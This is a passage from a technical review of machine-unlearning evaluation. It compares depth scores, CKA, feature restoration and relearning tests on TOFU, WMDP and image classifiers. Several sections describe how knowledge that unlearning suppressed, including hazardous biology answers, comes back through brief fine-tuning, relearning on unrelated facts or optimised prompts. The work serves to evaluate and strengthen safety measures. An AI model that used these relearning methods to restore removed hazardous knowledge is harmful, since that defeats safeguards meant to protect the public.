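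Kim and colleagues object to this kind of experiment because the model that receives a patch may produce the answer itself if it already contains the fact. In the UDS, the original model receives the patch, and it does contain the fact. Only the activations at the answer's positions come from another model, so the original model's later layers can still retrieve information from the author's name in the question.

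The baseline stage corrects for much of this, because the reference's activations get the same help and the key words still become much less probable. But the reference's activations may contain a wrong guess, such as another genre, which competes with the right answer. An unlearned activation that contains neither the answer nor a guess would compete less, so the original model could fill in the answer more easily and the score would be too low.

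### The comparison of 20 measures

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other measures, six of which are in the table. They first tested whether each measure could separate two groups of 30 models, one trained on data that included the 20 authors and one trained without them. The result is an AUROC, the probability that the measure correctly ranks a random pair of models, one from each group.

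They then tested how stable each measure was on 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods at various settings. One test compressed the weights to 4 bits. The other fine-tuned each model for one pass over the forget set and checked whether the measure changed as much as it did for the retrained reference under the same training. In both tests, the best possible score is 1.

| Measure | Separation (AUROC) | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning |
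|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio (outputs) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength (outputs) | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| ROUGE (outputs) | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The truth ratio is the statistic used to compute TOFU's forget quality. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights, and CKA measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Lee and colleagues argue that neither Fisher information nor CKA directly reflects what a model knows.

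Pairing each of the 30 models of one kind with each of the 30 of the other gives 900 pairs. The depth score ranks about 26 of them wrongly, the logit lens 66, Fisher information 259 and CKA 317. With so few models, the gap between the depth score and the logit lens could be chance, but the gap between these two and CKA is too large to be explained by chance.

The separation test used 60 models that either had or had not been trained on text about the authors. None had undergone unlearning, which can distort activations in ways that ordinary training does not. Nobody knows how much knowledge each of the 150 unlearned models retains, so their scores can't be checked directly. The stability tests also used a different set of models for each measure, because Lee and colleagues kept only those that had preserved at least 80% of their general ability and that the measure itself classed as unlearned.

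All of these comparisons used TOFU and a single Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers also tried the depth score on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but again on models trained without some of the TOFU authors, not on unlearned ones. Models that had never seen 10 of the 20 authors scored 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, close to the expected 0.5. The score therefore behaves sensibly in larger models, but whether it still detects suppressed knowledge in them is untested.

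### Scores by method

For each method, Lee and colleagues picked the settings that best balanced forgetting, privacy and general ability, without looking at the depth score. The table also includes their summary score for membership inference tests, which use a model's output probabilities to predict whether a text was in its training data. A value of 1 means the tests do as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained reference.

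| Method | Depth score | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| "I don't know", preference (IdkDPO) | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| "I don't know", likelihood (IdkNLL) | 0.251 | 0.000 |

UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions, but with the correct token made less likely. AltPO is DPO with an invented but plausible answer as the preferred one, and SimNPO is NPO without the comparison to the original model. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models trained with and without the data. By that cut-off, only UNDIAL and AltPO would count as having erased the model's knowledge of the authors.

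An unlearning method's settings matter about as much as the choice of method. When Lee and colleagues included the depth score in model selection, the best NPO model had a learning rate 2.5 times that of the model selected without it, and its depth score was 0.199 higher, at about 0.82. The DPO model in the "historical fiction" example scored 0.209 on that question, while the DPO model in the table averaged 0.686.

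Models tuned to maximize the likelihood of "I don't know" scored between 0.039 and 0.253 across all settings. One of them, which scored 0.076 overall, averaged 0.624 on yes/no questions, compared with 0.025 on people's names, 0.038 on titles, 0.049 on biographical details and 0.042 on descriptions. Yes/no questions made up only 21 of the 361 questions but contributed nearly half of that model's total score.

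Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" changes deeper layers for yes/no answers because it works like a negation of them, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a title. A simpler explanation is the position of the key words. In a yes/no answer, "Yes" is the first word, where training has taught the model to start saying "I don't know". For a name, the researchers first give the model an opening such as "The author's full name is", which takes it past the point where it would have declined. The rest of the answer then follows almost as before. Scoring yes/no answers after an opening such as "The answer is" would show which explanation is right.

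### Erased activations and intact weights

A low depth score shows that the original model's later layers can use the unlearned activation, but the unlearned model's own later layers may not be able to, since unlearning may have changed them. Someone with only the unlearned weights could not carry out the patch.

The last layer is a partial exception. If the output matrix has hardly changed, patching there gives nearly the same probabilities as running the unlearned model. In the "historical fiction" example, the unlearned model therefore still predicts each key token with about 65% of its original probability when given the start of the true answer, so it can evidently still use this knowledge.

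High scores are harder to interpret. Several methods score above 0.6, yet studies of the weights have found concept vectors almost unchanged after similar training, and restoring the original activations of late neurons has brought outputs close to those of the original model. These findings can all be correct, because the depth score measures what reaches the answer's position on a particular question. If unlearning lowers a neuron's coefficient, as in the earlier example with "Ron", the activation loses most of the answer and the depth score rises, but the value vector doesn't change. The score also rises, again with the value vector unchanged, if attention stops carrying information from an author's name to the position where the answer should appear. Both would be suppression as this report uses the term, but the depth score would indicate erasure.

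Noise can also raise the score, because the original model's later layers can't compensate for the vector RMU adds any better than the RMU model's own later layers can. The score can't exceed 1, so a very noisy activation can look the same as one that only lacks the facts about an author. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing general ability alongside the score. That test would detect a model that has collapsed, but not one that adds noise only on forbidden topics, because it would still do well on everything else.

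The studies also looked at different kinds of facts, since the concept vectors came from pretraining and TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning. If value vectors stay unchanged after unlearning, that is not evidence that TOFU's facts weren't erased. The retrained reference model, which has a depth score of 1 by definition, probably has nearly the same value vectors as the original model.

To compare the measures on the same knowledge, researchers would have to compute the depth score for pretrained concepts, for which they have no retrained reference. Lee and colleagues show that the second stage can be run alone. Ranking the 150 models by average drop, without the baseline, gave almost the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). However, the drops lack the full score's fixed scale. On WMDP, for example, researchers could use them to tell which of two models has activations that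 are less useful to the original model, but not whether either is close to a model that never learned the material.

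## Comparison with models never trained on the forgotten data

Judging what an unlearned model still holds requires knowing what a model never trained on the forgotten data would score on the same measurement. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but left out the airplanes. They then trained a linear probe on all ten classes, using a classifier's representation of each picture (its activations just before the final layer). The probe recognised 45% of the airplanes, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because features that a classifier learns from birds and ships also help with airplanes. An unlearned classifier that scored 0% on airplanes with this probe would therefore hold less information about them than a classifier never trained on them.

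Matching the retrained model's answers is not enough, because the unlearned model can still represent the same input differently. Suppose a classifier's final layer takes the first of a representation's two entries as its score. If the retrained model represents an airplane as (3, 0) and the unlearned model represents it as (3, 5), both give it a score of 3. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that a single training step can expose such a difference. If a step on example i changes only the final layer, the prediction for example j moves in proportion to the inner product of their representations. When i and j are the same airplane, this product is 9 in the retrained model and 34 in the unlearned one, so the unlearned model's score moves almost four times as far.

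For a whole set of examples on which the two models agree, the calculation gives

$$\sum_i\frac{\lVert F^{+}_{\mathrm{retr},i}-F^{+}_{\mathrm{unl},i}\rVert_F^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\lVert \Phi_{\mathrm{retr}}\Phi_{\mathrm{retr}}^{\top}-\Phi_{\mathrm{unl}}\Phi_{\mathrm{unl}}^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Here F⁺ holds a model's predictions for the whole set after a step on example i, η is the step size, g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and each row of Φ is one example's representation. The Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of representations. If the two models' Gram matrices differ, at least one of these steps will give the models different predictions.

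### What CKA measures and what it misses

The usual way to compare Gram matrices is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be two models' representations of the same inputs, one row per input. After subtracting the mean of each column, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices. CKA is 1 if the similarities between pairs of inputs in one model are proportional to those in the other, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

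Suppose two models process four photographs: a cat outdoors, a cat indoors, a dog outdoors and a dog indoors. The first model has one feature, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so X = (1, 1, −1, −1). The second model has this feature and another that is 1 outdoors and −1 indoors, and Y holds the values of both. All 16 entries of XXᵀ are 1 or −1, so its norm is 4. Each row of YYᵀ contains 2, −2 and two zeros, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. Multiplying the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding the products gives 16, so CKA is 16/(4 × 5.66) = 0.71.

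If the second feature is half as strong, CKA rises to 0.97, and if it is a tenth as strong, CKA exceeds 0.999. CKA can therefore miss a weak feature, even if that feature is all that remains of a forgotten fact. It also gives the same 0.71 whether unlearning has added the second feature or removed it.

Rotating all of a model's representations together, multiplying them all by the same constant, or adding the same vector to each does not change CKA. Ignoring rotation and scale is useful because two training runs can store the same feature in different neurons. Ignoring a shared vector is a problem for unlearning, because RMU adds nearly the same vector to every hazardous token. CKA subtracts the mean representation across inputs, which removes that vector if all the inputs are hazardous. At the layer where RMU acts, CKA could therefore be high for a model that can no longer answer hazardous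 questions. These invariances may help explain why CKA was so poor at detecting whether a model had learned TOFU's fictitious authors.

### Unlearned classifiers stay close to the original

Most comparisons with retrained models come from image classification, where retraining is practical. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. Retraining took more than three days, while the fastest unlearning methods took about half an hour.

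They computed CKA on three other image collections, including one of photographs of 200 bird species. They also tested how useful the representations were by assigning each bird photograph the species of its nearest neighbours. The table shows four of the nine methods they tested, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, other classes | CKA with retrained model, birds | Bird species accuracy |
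|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 0.821 | 43.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 1.000 | 36.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 0.847 | 43.3 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.832 | 39.0 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 0.638 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 0.098 | 10.4 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten picture its most likely label among the remaining classes. DUCK moves each forgotten picture's representation towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them on the retain set.

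All nine unlearned models were closer to the original than to the retrained model. Pseudo-labelling nearly matched the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten classes, but its representations were as useful as the original's for telling birds apart. Kim and colleagues suspect that such methods mainly adjust the final layer, which is the easiest way to satisfy a loss on the outputs. Their evidence is that unlearning with only the final layer trainable produced models with similar representations and output scores.

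When the classes to forget were chosen at random, the original and retrained models were fairly similar (CKA 0.88), probably because many related classes remained. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 to 300 classes that most resembled the pictures in each test collection, which made the retrained model differ more from the original. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK still matched the retrained model's outputs well, but their representation scores fell as the number of forgotten classes grew.

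### Retrained models also differ from one another

Kim and colleagues compared every model with a single retrained one, which scored 1 because they compared it with itself. But a second model retrained with a different random seed would have scored less than 1. An unlearned model also starts from the original's weights, so it inherits the chance effects of the original's training. It could stay closer to the original than to any separately trained model even if it had forgotten all the data it was meant to forget. This problem affects the bird accuracies less, because they don't depend on matching a particular model.

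Yong and colleagues measured the variation directly by training ten models on data without airplanes, each with a different seed, and calculating a reference range for CKA between pairs of them. On airplane pictures the range was 0.78 to 0.84, so a perfect unlearning method should score about 0.8. On the other classes it was 0.91 to 0.94. The models started from weights pretrained on another image set, so fully independent runs might vary more.

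The table compares models produced by seven unlearning methods with these ten retrained models. The CKA figures are averages over the ten, and the last column gives the accuracy of the linear probe described above.

| Model | CKA, airplanes | CKA, other classes | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2 |
| Another retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1 |
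| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4 |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2 |

All methods except Boundary Shrink had reduced the model's own accuracy on airplanes to almost zero. But every method fell well below the reference range for airplane pictures, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the mismatch.

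The methods closest to the retrained models by CKA are not always the closest by probe accuracy. POUR-P has one of the highest CKA scores, but the probe still recognised 83% of airplanes from its representations. By CKA, SCRUB is further from the retrained models than the original model is, yet its probe accuracy is almost the same as theirs. A low CKA score shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but the difference may not be leftover knowledge.

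Unlearned and retrained models differ partly in how they represent data the model should keep. Yong and colleagues measured how unlearning shifted the average representation and compared the direction of that shift with the shift from the original model to a retrained one. The cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.93 for airplanes, the forgotten class. For the retained classes, it ranged from −0.34 to 0.40, compared with 0.54 for another retrained model. Three of the seven methods had negative values, meaning they moved the retained classes slightly against the direction of retraining.

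CKA scores depend heavily on which layer is compared. Yong and colleagues computed CKA after each of the four main stages of the classifier, a ResNet-18. After the first three, even the original model scored about 0.9, and only methods that had badly damaged the model scored much lower. Early layers mostly detect simple visual patterns, which a model can learn without seeing airplanes. High similarity in these layers therefore doesn't show whether a model has forgotten airplanes, and averaging CKA over all layers would hide most of the difference.

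### Restoring features with a sparse autoencoder

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested unlearning by intervening on features. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on the large image collection ImageNet-21K, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNette, each with ten classes. They then made it forget one class with each of 12 methods. One method was retraining, in which they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on only the other nine classes.

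Sparse autoencoders split the activations of layers 8, 9 and 10 into features. For each class, the researchers selected the 20 or 40 features whose activity best predicted it. Removing these features from the original model lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the others by less than one point. To test an unlearned model, they moved each selected feature j towards its value in the original model on the same picture:

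$$\hat h_j=h^{\mathrm{unl}}_j+\alpha\left(h^{\mathrm{orig}}_j-h^{\mathrm{unl}}_j\right)$$

They decoded the result back into activations and ran the unlearned model's remaining layers on them. If the model recognised the forgotten class again, they counted the unlearning as suppression.

After restoration at layer 10, eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% accuracy on the forgotten class in both datasets. Retraining was one of them and reached 99% in both. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress class information, and that retraining does not remove features the model learned in pretraining.

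The result for retraining also casts doubt on the test. The retrained classifier was fine-tuned without any labelled examples of birds, so nothing had taught its final layers to answer "bird". The intervention itself may have caused that answer. The researchers set α to 10, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one ends up at 15.5. The restored values also come from the original model's processing of the same picture, so they already identify the class. Copying late coefficients into an unlearned language model has the same problem.

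The retrained model is better used as a baseline. On ImageNette, restoration at layer 9 gave 85% accuracy for the retrained model and 83% for a model trained to forget using random labels. By this measure, the random-label model keeps about as much information about the class as one never fine-tuned on it.

EU-K, which resets and retrains some of the last layers, scored 0% at every layer. Jang and colleagues interpret this as effective deletion. But if the reset layers come after the point of intervention, they may not use the restored features, which could still be present in the earlier layers.

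### Evidence that unlearning can come closer

*AI Engram* is a counterexample to the claim that unlearned models always stay nearer the original. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed a class from image classifiers by editing the weights with a formula instead of training further. For every layer, they measured how strongly each direction of its input was active on the forgotten class and on the others, then reduced the weights' response to that direction by the forgotten class's share of the total. For example, if a direction has a strength of 9 on the forgotten class and 1 on the rest, the full edit removes 90% of the response to it. With the best setting for edit size, the edited classifiers had high CKA with the retrained model and low CKA with the original, and they came closer to the retrained model than classifiers produced by the other methods did.

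Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, found that existing methods can closely match the outputs of retrained vision transformers. Their main score multiplies three terms, one each for the forget set, the retain set and new test images. Each term is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. On CIFAR-100, the best method scored 0.975 with Swin-Tiny, compared with 0.670 without unlearning. It was a form of gradient difference that unlearned the least memorised images first. Using CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, they also found that unlearning mainly changed later layers, more abruptly in one type of transformer than in another.

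Such a model may produce the right outputs through different internal changes from those retraining makes, but changes in late layers alone do not show this, because retraining also changed mostly late layers in Yong and colleagues' experiments. The task also required less internal change, since hardly any feature had to disappear. Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 individual images rather than a whole class, and a retrained model still classified about 69% of those images correctly.

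### Comparing features in both directions

Dolgova and colleagues also proposed a measure that addresses two weaknesses of CKA comparisons. It compares groups of models, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run, and it distinguishes features that an unlearned model lacks from features it still has but should have lost.

They run the same images through 20 retrained models that differ only in random seed. In each model, principal component analysis finds the directions along which the representations vary most. Every direction has a strength and a response pattern, which consists of one number per image. Patterns that correlate well across models form a cluster, and each cluster counts as one feature. For feature t of the retrained group, let w_t be its average strength and ρ_t its best correlation with any pattern in a group of 20 unlearned models. With γ as the correlation that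 counts as a full match, the discrepancy is

$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{\rho_t}{\gamma}\right)^2},\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (w_t\,d_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

Suppose the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 3. The unlearned models fully match the stronger one but reach only 0.6 of the threshold for the other. The penalties are 0 and 0.8, and D is 2.4/5 = 0.48. Here D measures what the unlearned models are missing, but if the groups are swapped, it measures which of the unlearned models' features no retrained model has.

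The researchers tested eight methods on a small vision transformer, removing 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. Retraining without those classes removed some of the original model's features and added new ones, in similar amounts. On images of the forgotten classes, no unlearning method produced features close to those of the retrained models. Some methods stayed near the original model, while others moved far from it in other directions. For one version of gradient difference, most of the mismatch came from missing features, which suggests that it suppressed too much.

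Missing features made the models less accurate on a new task. Dolgova and colleagues froze each model's representation and trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The retrained models reached 90.3% accuracy. Models that had unlearned by training on random labels had the largest discrepancy on these images, 0.160, and reached only 75.5%. Adding the missing features to models that had unlearned with another method, SalUn, recovered most of the lost accuracy, whereas adding random features did not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the missing features matter for accuracy.

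The original model had the smallest discrepancy on the flower images, at 0.049, and an accuracy of 89.7%. Counting only missing features can therefore give a good score to a model that has unlearned nothing, so the comparison needs to run in both directions. The measure is also lenient, because a feature counts as recovered if just one of the 20 unlearned models has it.

Retraining without the forget set can produce features that the original model lacks, even though it uses less data. Dolgova and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the deleted share is. In their example, a simple shortcut predicts the label in all the data, while a second signal agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, they scale the signal so that the retain set contributes 0.99 × 0.01 to its average and the forget set contributes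 −0.01 × 0.99. These cancel, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, nothing cancels the signal, and in the retrained model it eventually outweighs the shortcut by a factor that grows without limit.

In this example, training on random labels leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the new feature, even when combined with fine-tuning on the retain set. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance but can take almost as long as retraining. The cancellation is contrived, since the signal has to be about ten times larger in the forgotten examples. The example proves that unlearning sometimes has to teach a model something new, but not that this is common.

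### What carries over to language models

The mathematical results apply to language models too, because a transformer also ends by multiplying a vector by an output matrix. Two language models can therefore give the same answer to every prompt even though their internals differ, and then diverge after a little more training.

The measured similarities are harder to apply to language models. In several of these experiments, the removed class makes up 10% or more of the training images, whereas a deletion request may concern a few sentences among billions. Kim and colleagues consider CKA too coarse to detect the removal of a single example. Unlearning may also change different parts of the model. It can work mainly through the final layer of an image classifier, but it hardly changed the output matrix in the language models that Hong and colleagues studied.

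TOFU offers the closest parallel because it has a retrained reference model. The reference and the original share all their pretraining and differ in whether their fine-tuning data included a few invented authors, so a measure dominated by strong features has little to detect. Lee and colleagues' depth score, which uses activation patching, is more sensitive and reliably distinguished many models trained without the invented authors from models trained on them.

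Comparing outputs alone also gives conflicting results for language models. Kwon and colleagues applied their formula to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU's fictional author profiles. The resulting model passed TOFU's test against the retrained reference, with a p-value of about 0.86, but scored only 0.65 on a privacy measure where the reference scores 1. A model unlearned with NPO failed the test, with a p-value of 0.01, but scored 0.95 on privacy.

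For facts learned in pretraining, repeating only the fine-tuning does not produce a model that was never trained on them. The retrained vision transformers of Jang and colleagues had the same limitation, since their pretraining data probably included many birds. A proper reference model for hazardous knowledge has to be pretrained without the hazardous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues pretrained language models on text from which they had filtered material related to dangerous biology. Comparing the activations of a filtered model, an unfiltered one and unlearned versions of the unfiltered one would extend the image experiments to a setting much closer to WMDP. Separating the effect of the missing text from random variation between runs would require several training runs of each kind, which is expensive at the scale of pretraining.

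## Why further training restores forgotten knowledge

Pretraining a reference model without hazardous text is expensive, so researchers more often train an unlearned model a little further and test whether the knowledge returns. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on only five examples from the retain set, and its score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, two points short of the original model (cited in Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*). Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

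Many relearning tests train the model on the forget set itself and count the steps until it answers correctly again. Any model can learn facts by training on them, so that count means little unless it is compared with the count for a model that was never trained on those facts before.

### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if the unlearned weights carry no information about it:

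$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training text reflected that, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another and split them at random into T (80%) and V (20%). They make the model unlearn both, fine-tune it on T alone, and measure its accuracy on V. Since T contains no information about V, any answers the model recovers must come from its weights.

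They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, and randomly generated birthdays of invented people. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. To score each method, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. Every score was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

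The scale slightly overstates recovery because guessing scores above zero. If the original model's accuracy is 80%, a score of 88% means an accuracy of 70.4%, but a model that guesses among four options would score 31%. Measured from the guessing level, the recovery is about 82%. Fine-tuning also often restored the facts when Deeb and Roger left out the retain loss, which protects the model's other abilities during unlearning, so the result doesn't depend on the need to protect them.

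Unlearning might hide each fact separately, in which case training on T would not uncover V. To examine this possibility, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the unlearned facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, to 98% accuracy, and then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to hide particular people's dates. Accuracy fell to 32% on the forgotten birthdays and was 72% on the retained ones. Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 92%. Deeb and Roger still expect the test to miss facts that are hidden separately, so a failure to recover V would not prove removal.

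### Does the test teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that some relearning tests add new information to the model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. They attribute the rise to patterns that the questions share. But their benchmark has ten questions per author, so if they split it by question rather than by author, some of the gain may have come from facts the model learned about the same authors during fine-tuning.

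Deeb and Roger's results on the birthdays dataset largely answer this objection. When they took a Llama model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T, it reached at most 31.2% on V, about six points above guessing. Re-teaching can therefore explain only a small part of the recovery on that dataset. The other three datasets lack this control because Llama had learned those facts in pretraining.

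The worry is more serious for WMDP. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after relearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which accuracy had risen and in 14% of the rest. The sample is tiny, but a model could learn from T that long, detailed options tend to be right and then score better on V without knowing the facts.

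How much knowledge relearning appears to restore also depends on how researchers score answers. Feng and colleagues found that relearning restored WMDP accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It restored less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for NPO models. Relearning also took fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for relearning, so their results don't depend on matching formats, but they may depend on the multiple-choice format.

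Feng and colleagues extend the objection to optimised prompts. A string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the WMDP biology answers that one such prompt recovered. A prompt could therefore carry the answers, but the search for this one used fewer than ten questions, which contain no information about most of the other answers.

### Four outcomes of relearning

Relearning does not always succeed. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify the outcomes into four regimes using two distinctions. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set almost to its original level. They set no numerical boundaries between the regimes.

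They tested Yi-6B on scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. Some models received a single unlearning request and others up to 100 in a row. The table gives one example of each regime on Yi-6B. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Regime | Unlearning | Forget set, unlearned (%) | Forget set, relearned (%) | Retain set, unlearned (%) |
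|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent with drift penalty, 1 request | 71.0 | about 77 | 58.5 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, six times the learning rate | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests | 27.8 | 31.5 | 51.4 |

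Unlearning succeeds only if the forgetting is irreversible and non-catastrophic, and Xu and colleagues never saw this in their main experiments. They came closest with WAGLE, which applies gradient difference only to the most influential weights, and only when the relearning data contained nothing from the forget set. The example in their table used unrelated text. Even this result is doubtful, because performance on the retain set fell 14 points, a substantial loss, and they do not report what effect a little forget data would have had. In another collapsed Yi-6B model, retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy from 0% to 67%.

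Whether Qwen recovered through relearning depended on the number of unlearning requests. After six requests carried out by gradient ascent, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 80.1% to zero, and relearning brought it back to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, the score stayed at zero even after relearning.

Most of these tests retrained the model on the forget set itself, so they may have taught it the answers again. Retrained models sometimes did better than the original, reaching as high as 83.8% accuracy on the forget set. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had reorganised the model's representations helpfully, but a second round of training on the same texts is a simpler explanation. But retraining on an equal amount of unrelated text also raised one collapsed model's accuracy from 0% to 65.7%. Some of that gain may reflect general language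 ability, since accuracy here presumably measures how well the model predicts the next word of an abstract or program.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far unlearning had moved the activations, using CKA, Fisher information and several measures based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in descending order. One measure, the mean PCA distance, tracks the average activation along the original model's first two components. If it moves by a_ℓ along the first and b_ℓ along the second in layer ℓ, and the model has L layers, the distance is

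$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_\ell^2+b_\ell^2}$$

In the two gradient-ascent examples with 100 requests, the distance D was 11.5 in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't. Task accuracy had collapsed in both, so it could not have predicted which would recover. But no single threshold of D predicts recovery across models. Another Yi-6B model recovered almost completely with a D of 31.7. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a D of only 1.3 after NPO at a high learning rate, yet it regained just 43.6%, compared with 80% after gentler unlearning.

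### Repairing what many facts share

Sondej and Yang argue that training on one forgotten fact can bring back others because unlearning mostly damages representations that many facts share, and fine-tuning on any of those facts repairs them. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact itself, but also by damaging the model's representation of what "capital" means or of the pattern that an answer follows "is". They compared the weight updates that different facts produce in a small Llama model. By this measure, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

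A small example shows how the repair works. Suppose an answer's score depends on two weights. The first weight's input is 3 for any question about a capital, and the second's is 1 for France and 0 for Spain. If the question about France is the one to be forgotten, gradient-based unlearning lowers each weight in proportion to its input on that question, say by 1.5 and 0.5. The score for "Paris" drops by 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, and the score for "Madrid" drops by 3 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 4.5.

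Suppose we now fine-tune the model on Spain alone. The second weight receives no input, so it doesn't change, and training restores "Madrid" by raising the first weight by 1.5. This also restores 4.5 of the 5 points that "Paris" had lost, although the training data didn't mention France. If unlearning had instead lowered only the second weight, by 5, "Paris" would have lost the same 5 points, but training on Spain would have restored none of them.

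Sondej and Yang's evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning. In each run, they marked the point where loss on the retain data had risen by 0.1%. Relearning undid much of the forgetting after this point, but accuracy usually did not climb above its level at that point. This could explain why the methods in Deeb and Roger's test did so badly, since those models had lost up to 5% of their accuracy elsewhere. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or data.

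### How quickly each direction recovers

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP outputs on a forget set. The first few components accounted for most of the variance. These dominant components tend to represent what many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the minor components are more specific to individual texts.

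Let h_o be an activation in the original model, h_u the same activation after unlearning, h_r after relearning, and v_k the k-th component. The change ratio is the share of unlearning's total movement that lies along component k. The recovery ratio is the share of that movement which relearning reverses:

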